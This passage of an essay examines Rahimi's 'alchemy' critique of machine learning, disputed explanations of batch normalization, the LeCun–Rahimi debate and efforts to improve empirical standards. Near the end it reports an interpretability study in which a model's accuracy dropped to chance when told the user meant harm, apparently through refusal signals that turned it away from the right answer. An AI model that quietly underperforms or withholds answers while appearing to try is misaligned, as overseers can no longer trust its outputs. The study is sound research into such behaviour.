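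The original explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, is still repeated even though the evidence for it has not held up. In July 2025, Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the same kind of award Rahimi was accepting when he gave his talk. Ioffe called his own talk *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected*. According to *BatchNorm ten years on*, a viewer's notes on the talk, about halfway through he discussed research that had tried to prove or disprove the proposed reasons the method works. But the conference's award page reprints the 2015 abstract, which presents internal covariate shift as the problem to solve, and the viewer also writes that normalization reduces it. The IEEE page, by contrast, describes the 2015 explanation as contested.

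### A smoother loss surface?

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization speeds up training by making the loss surface smoother. If the loss is the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights, the gradient is the slope at one point. Gradient descent relies on the slope being much the same a full step away. This is more likely on a smooth surface, so steps can be longer. To measure smoothness, they stopped at points during training, moved in the direction of the gradient and computed it again. Early in training, the gradient changed by almost a hundred times less in a VGG network with batch normalization than in one without it.

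Santurkar and colleagues also tried dividing by other measures of an activation's size, such as the average absolute value, instead of the standard deviation. The distributions shifted more with these variants than with no normalization, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization. In the linear network, the average absolute value did better. All the variants smoothed the surface. They concluded that the benefit of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

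Their main theorem compares two networks with identical weights, one of which has a normalization layer inserted at some point. Take one unit just before that point. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the unit's outputs for the m examples in a batch, and let ĝ be the same list for the normalized network. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²)·(‖g‖² − m·ḡ² − (g·ŷ)²/m)

where ḡ is the average of the slopes and ŷ is the list of normalized outputs. The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would move all the outputs up together or stretch them in proportion. Normalization undoes both changes, so neither can affect the loss any more. If γ is no larger than σ, the surface can't get steeper, and it usually gets flatter.

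This holds for any weights, but only for one added layer at one moment in training, with γ and β constant. If γ is larger than σ, the theorem allows a steeper surface. It also doesn't show that the surface is smoother along the path training takes, because it compares the two networks only when their weights are the same, and networks that start from the same weights soon have different ones.

One of the paper's smaller results is wrong. Santurkar and colleagues stated that normalization brings the nearest good solution closer to the starting weights. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refute this with a counterexample that has one unit, two weights and three data points. They start the unit at its best weights, 1 and 3. If the statement were true, these weights would also be optimal for the normalized unit, but its gradient there is not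 zero. The example proves only that the advantage isn't guaranteed, so the title overstates the result. Santurkar and colleagues' main theorem doesn't depend on the refuted statement.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) posed a more serious challenge in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They tracked the curvature of the loss surface during full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. As with the two-layer network, gradient descent overshoots by more at every step if the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. In most of the networks they tried, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. With a step size of 0.01, for example, it settled near 200. The loss jumped up and down but kept falling in the long run, although one would expect training to blow up unless it stayed under the limit. They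 named this regime the edge of stability.

Networks with batch normalization behaved the same way. At a given step size, the curvature reached the same limit with or without it, so Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that normalization makes the surface smoother along the path that training takes. They also reinterpreted the 2018 measurements. In one plot, the values for both VGG networks hover around 20, which is 2 divided by the step size of 0.1. In another, the surface of the ordinary 25-layer network looks much rougher than that of the normalized one, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured it over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. When measured over the length of one step, the two surfaces were similarly smooth.

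The smoothing account hasn't been refuted, however. If training drives the curvature up to a limit that depends only on the step size, then two networks with the same step size will show the same curvature whatever normalization does, so comparing them is a weak test of that account. Cohen and colleagues allow that the roughness at a distance of 30 steps may explain why normalized networks tolerate longer steps, which matters because longer steps cut Google's training time from 15 days to three. Their exact result also applies only to full-batch training, which practitioners almost never use. With small batches, the curvature doesn't settle at a predictable value.

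Their figures are evidence against the simplest version of the account. At a step size of 0.16, a VGG network with batch normalization finished training in 329 steps, while one without it needed 1,782. Both were subject to the same limit on curvature, so the maximum curvature along the path can't explain why the network with batch normalization trained five times faster.

### What else normalization does

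Some of that speed may come from the way normalization treats the size of the weights. If all the weights leading into a normalized unit double, its outputs double, but so do their mean and standard deviation, so the normalized values stay the same. Only the direction of the weights matters. Grosse derives a side effect that he believes Ioffe and Szegedy didn't know about. The gradient is always at right angles to these weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem every step makes them longer, and the longer they are, the less a step turns them. The effective step size is η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weights, so doubling their length cuts it to a quarter. The effective step size therefore falls automatically during training, whereas engineers otherwise lower it by hand. Santurkar and colleagues mention related work by Jonas Kohler and others, who proved that adjusting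 length and direction separately can make training much faster on some simple problems.

The effective step can also grow while the loss is still falling, as Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved for linear regression with batch normalization in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*. The learned scale γ multiplies the gradient, so as γ grows, each step turns the weights further, until they swing away from the right direction and the loss suddenly jumps late in training. The swing lengthens the weights, which makes the effective step smaller again and ends the spike. In large models, such spikes can force engineers to restart from an earlier save. Gao and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism in a simplified model and don't claim that it explains the spikes in large networks.

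Normalization has another effect in networks with skip connections, where the outputs of successive blocks of layers add up to a running total. At the start of training, the output of a block that ends in a normalization layer has variance 1. By the hundredth block the total has a variance of about 100, so a single block hardly changes it. A very deep network therefore starts out behaving much like a shallow one, which is easier to train. Engineers can get the same effect by multiplying each block's output by a small number. In 2021 a team at DeepMind combined this idea with other substitutes to train image classifiers that matched the best normalized ones without normalizing any activations.

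Transformers, the networks behind language models, mostly use layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance from the activations for a single token. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu, Yann LeCun and others replaced these layers with the function γ·tanh(αx) + β, where α is learned. The function acts on each number separately, squashing extreme values without computing a mean or variance. Their transformers generally performed as well as normalized ones. This is further evidence that a network can train well without fixing the mean and variance of its activations, though Rahimi was discussing batch normalization rather than layer normalization.

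Grosse quotes Rahimi's "almost nothing" to his students and warns them against it. He points out that critics often ignore the other reasons given in the 2015 paper: normalization keeps units out of the flat parts of the sigmoid, the randomness of the batches discourages overfitting, and training stays stable with large steps. Santurkar and colleagues had considered some of these, but thought they were simple consequences of how the method works and did little to reveal the underlying cause. Grosse doubts that there is a single cause. He compares asking why batch normalization helps to asking an organic chemist what nitrogen does, since different effects dominate in different networks.

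## What did he ask researchers to do, and was the demand sound?

Rahimi wanted more work like the noise experiment of Santurkar and colleagues, which was meant to test whether a popular explanation was true, not to raise accuracy. In the speech he asked listeners to think of the experiments they had run in the past year to do well on a dataset, and then of those they had run to explain something puzzling. He thought they ran plenty of the first kind and should run far more of the second. He said simple experiments and simple theorems are the building blocks for understanding larger systems.

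Many people took this as a demand for more mathematics. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht replied that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks, which are standard datasets with a scoring rule, or trying things until something works. They were thinking of experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain complicated systems. Recht said in 2018 that physicists often shrink a question to a toy problem, a version small enough to expose the cause. With a neural network, that might mean changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed, and predicting beforehand what should happen if a proposed explanation is right.

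Rahimi and Recht also denied wanting to slow the field down. They asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and would still accept "because it worked" as a last resort. The demand is modest, but explaining old methods takes time that researchers could spend inventing new ones. Rahimi and Recht expected good explanations to make more people productive, which would make up for that time.

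### LeCun's objection

LeCun, like Dijkgraaf, argued from the history of technology. Engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, airplanes before aerodynamics and radios before information theory. He thought theory lags behind in a young, successful field because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He compared blaming practitioners for this lag to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the limits of its efficiency.

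LeCun called the criticism dangerous because he had seen a similar attitude lead most machine learning researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well in many applications. Kernel machines have convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path ends at the lowest value. Neural networks generally don't, so nobody could guarantee that training one would reach the lowest loss, and researchers moved to methods with proofs. Among these LeCun listed "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the prize. He compared sticking to such methods to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere.

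This episode supports Rahimi at least as much as LeCun. By LeCun's account, there was ample experimental evidence for neural networks, and people disregarded it because it lacked a theorem. Researchers who were rigorous in the addendum's sense would have trusted the experiments. LeCun's explanation of why theory lags also suggests that theory was due by 2017, because neural networks had been commercially important for several years. LeCun himself was organizing a workshop to interest mathematicians in them, and he told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining that others didn't.

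The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi had not made. That is mostly right, since Rahimi never proposed giving up a method because nobody could prove anything about it. But he had praised the theorists who once policed the poster sessions, so listeners could naturally think he wanted the old conference back, along with its preferences.

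In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, Boaz Barak agreed that a lack of theory should not hold back practical work, but pointed out that somebody who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, does well to start where it is lit and then extend the light. This works only if simple cases resemble complex ones, and a result about a two-layer network may not carry over to one with a hundred layers. Even for two layers, Rahimi seems to have misidentified why gradient descent made slow progress. But his example was small and public, so anyone with a laptop could look for the mistake.

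### Theorems or teaching?

Rahimi replied within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He said that a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had given him the same advice a year earlier, that a small group had struggled to make progress, and that the speech was a plea for help. He then described the problem as one of pedagogy and said that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wrote that LeCun had probably run more experiments than almost anyone and gained good intuitions from them. Newcomers, he said, saw only magic, because experts discussed whole models and not the small parts that made them work. He wrote that the rigor he was asking for consisted of "pedagogical nuggets".

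This demand was friendlier than the one in the speech, and slightly different. Rahimi had told the audience that he was worried about systems that govern health care. Better teaching does little for those systems if what the experts teach is wrong, so somebody has to test the intuitions before passing them on. A clear lesson on internal covariate shift, for example, would only have spread the mistake faster.

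Synced reported that LeCun agreed about teaching and welcomed simple, general theorems. But he doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would ever exist, for the same reasons that we have no general formula for how a fluid flows or how three bodies move under gravity. The comparison is less discouraging than he intended, because experiments can produce useful rules without a general formula. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds ran dye through water in a glass pipe and found that a single number, computed from the water's speed and viscosity and the pipe's width, roughly predicts when smooth flow turns turbulent. Engineers still use that number. LeCun may be right about theorems, but Rahimi asked mostly for experiments.

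Yiran Chen of Duke University told Synced that the two positions hardly contradicted each other. They did differ over what the field was neglecting. LeCun feared that critics would discourage invention, while Rahimi thought invention was doing fine. Huszár pictured machine learning as a graph of methods linked by their known connections. Researchers can add a strange new method, find a connection that explains an existing one, or fill an obvious gap in a pattern. In his view, people celebrate new methods, spend most of their time filling gaps because that is the safest way to publish, and give too little credit for explanations.

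Huszár also thought that benchmarks could suppress invention. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method of producing images, was highly influential, but by late 2017 he thought it would be rejected because its pictures weren't pretty enough. This should have worried LeCun, because reviewers who dismiss an idea for not setting a record make the same mistake as those who dismissed neural networks for lacking a proof.

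He was willing to use methods that lacked a theory, but he objected to careless evaluation. Researchers run many variants and report the one that looks best. If 20 useless changes each have a 5% chance of appearing to help, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. When Huszár found theoretical faults in two published methods, people replied that the methods worked. He answered that it is still a problem if a method works for reasons other than those its inventors gave.

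LeCun still rejected the word "alchemy" in 2023, when VentureBeat quoted him as finding it funny that believers in theory dismiss "bona fide engineering and empirical science" as alchemy. According to *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, he again said that blind trust in theory had caused the neglect of neural networks between 1995 and 2010. But Rahimi and Recht had said they wanted empirical science.

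### Lessons from a camera lens

In 2018 Rahimi illustrated the building blocks he had in mind by comparing a deep network with a camera lens. His example lens had 36 elements, and its designers had added each one to correct a particular flaw in the image. They could do this because they knew what an element does to light, such as bending it or spreading its colors. An engineer who inherits a deep network has no such vocabulary for describing what its layers do, so she can't tell which ones she can safely change.

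Lens designers also have theories at several levels of detail. Ray optics, the simplest, approximates wave optics, which approximates Maxwell's equations, which follow from quantum physics. A designer uses the simplest level that answers the question. Rahimi admitted that some of these theories began with silly assumptions, such as waves in an invisible ether, but engineers could still calculate with them. By that standard, an explanation of a network can rest on false assumptions, provided that it makes correct predictions. Internal covariate shift didn't meet this standard, because nobody could use it to calculate how much faster a network would train.

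LeCun cited Galileo's telescope as an artifact that came before its theory, but Rahimi used it as an example of what an engineer can't do without theory. Galileo managed a magnification of ten but could not remove the colored fringes or widen the view. Later events complicate Rahimi's example. Newton's theory led him to conclude that no combination of lenses could remove the fringes, so he built a telescope with a mirror instead. In the 1750s the optician John Dollond repeated one of Newton's experiments, got a different result, and later patented a lens that largely cured the problem. Because a simple experiment corrected the theory, this history supports the addendum better than it supports Rahimi's comparison with optics.

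Rahimi then listed six observations about deep networks, including that they can memorize random labels and yet do well on new data, and tried to arrange the published explanations in levels. He failed because researchers disputed some of the observations, the explanations didn't build on one another, and he suspected that several were untrue. He noted that he had spent only a Saturday afternoon on the attempt, while optics had taken 300 years. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar obstacle eight years later: when a network does something surprising, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data.

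### What a careful paper would contain

D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Alex Wiltschko and Rahimi turned the request into practical rules in *Winner's Curse?*, a position paper presented in Vancouver in April 2018. They argued that standards of evidence had not kept pace with results, and that this was slowing progress. In one of their examples, other researchers had removed most of the complexity from a leading translation system, and it then translated better and ran more efficiently.

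They proposed ablation studies, in which researchers remove the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They also wanted wider tuning, a thorough search for the best settings of every method in a comparison, including the old one. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) recounts how Gábor Melis and colleagues had found that a series of supposedly better language models owed their gains to tuning. When the models were tuned equally, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

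Another proposal is sliced analysis, which means reporting results separately for different kinds of case. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on the common cases, which make up 95% of the data, and lowers it from 90% to 73% on the rest. Average accuracy still rises to 92%, so the new model would score higher on a benchmark.

These rules would catch many errors, but a paper can follow them all without explaining anything. If two parts of a network do the same job, removing either one changes little, so an ablation study wrongly makes both look unimportant. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. They were more concerned with how researchers write about causes, and their main example of speculation presented as explanation was internal covariate shift. A later paper had called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep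 networks hard to train. Lipton and Steinhardt also found this fault in Steinhardt's own papers. They suggested that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system to work.

They gave LeCun's side some support too. Reviewers like mathematics, so authors include it whether or not it is relevant to the claim. The paper that introduced Adam included a convergence theorem for convex problems, although Adam was meant mainly for non-convex ones, and the proof turned out to be wrong. If reviewers take a call for rigor as a call for theorems, authors will write more theorems like that one.

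The best argument against stricter standards came from readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's draft. They suggested that research might advance faster through many rough studies than a few careful ones, just as stochastic gradient descent usually beats the exact version by taking many rough steps instead of a few precise ones. The 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and the experiments took so much computing, that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted this example but replied that the extra work often takes only a few days. They added that sloppiness was more a consequence of deep learning's success than a cause, since much of that success had come from careful experiments.

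That seems right for most papers. But the exception has grown, because nobody will train a very large language model 20 times to learn what each part contributes. Researchers have to study smaller models and hope the results carry over, so Barak's question about the ground beyond the lamp is more pressing than it was in 2017.

### Where the request stands

Researchers now have more places to present the kind of work Rahimi wanted. The 2024 workshop where Kolter defended alchemy, for example, was about scientific methods for understanding neural networks. But corrections are still hard to publish, so *Position* (2025) proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences and included a critique of a prominent conference paper as an example.

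Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why the field could get so far without doing what Rahimi asked. He distinguishes conceptual rigor (clear terms), epistemic rigor (scientific understanding) and operational rigor (systems that perform reliably). Aircraft makers test designs that theory already constrains, whereas AI developers use testing in place of theory and can train the next system directly on whatever the test measures. Medical researchers can't improve treatments that way, for practical and ethical reasons. AI developers can also often improve a system by adding data and computing power, without knowing why it works. But a system that scores well on a test may do worse in a different setting. Image classifiers, for example, are much better at recognizing cows on grass than on a beach.

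Nguyen does find some successes of the kind Rahimi hoped for. One is the discovery of scaling laws, curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. In the version Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times the computing power lowers a language model's loss by about 11%. Developers use these curves to predict the results of expensive training runs, though the curves don't explain why the loss falls. Theorists studying networks of infinite width also learned how the best step size changes as a network grows, so engineers can tune a small model and transfer the setting to a large one. This result is about as close as anyone has come to a simple theorem with practical value.

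He thinks operational rigor may be enough to build very capable systems but not to make them safe, because safety depends on what a system will never do, including in untested situations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since lowered its ambitions for understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team used to aim for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms but now favors work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and the team needs to investigate misbehavior in current models. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These teams work mainly on the black-box problem, and Rahimi never asked for a complete account, so their change is only indirect evidence about his request.

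Small experiments on large models are still producing explanations. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They could not tell from the score alone whether the model had lost track of the answer or was withholding it. Inside the model, they found that signals for harm and refusal combined to turn its attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal brought accuracy back to 93%, which is good evidence that they had found most of the cause. They present the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one artificial situation.

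Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* comes closer to Rahimi's own question because it examines how a network's design affects what it learns. Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to respond to unrelated things; a famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The accepted explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same one to represent unrelated things. Cammarata, who had helped to establish that explanation, retrained the network with newer design features but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things the most, but they just responded to broader categories,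 such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

Cammarata calls his conclusion a working hypothesis, and it depends on human judgment of what counts as one job. His audits of language models are rougher than the image experiments, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed with tiny artificial networks that superposition can happen. If Cammarata is right, that experiment was sound but did not justify the conclusion drawn from it about InceptionV1.
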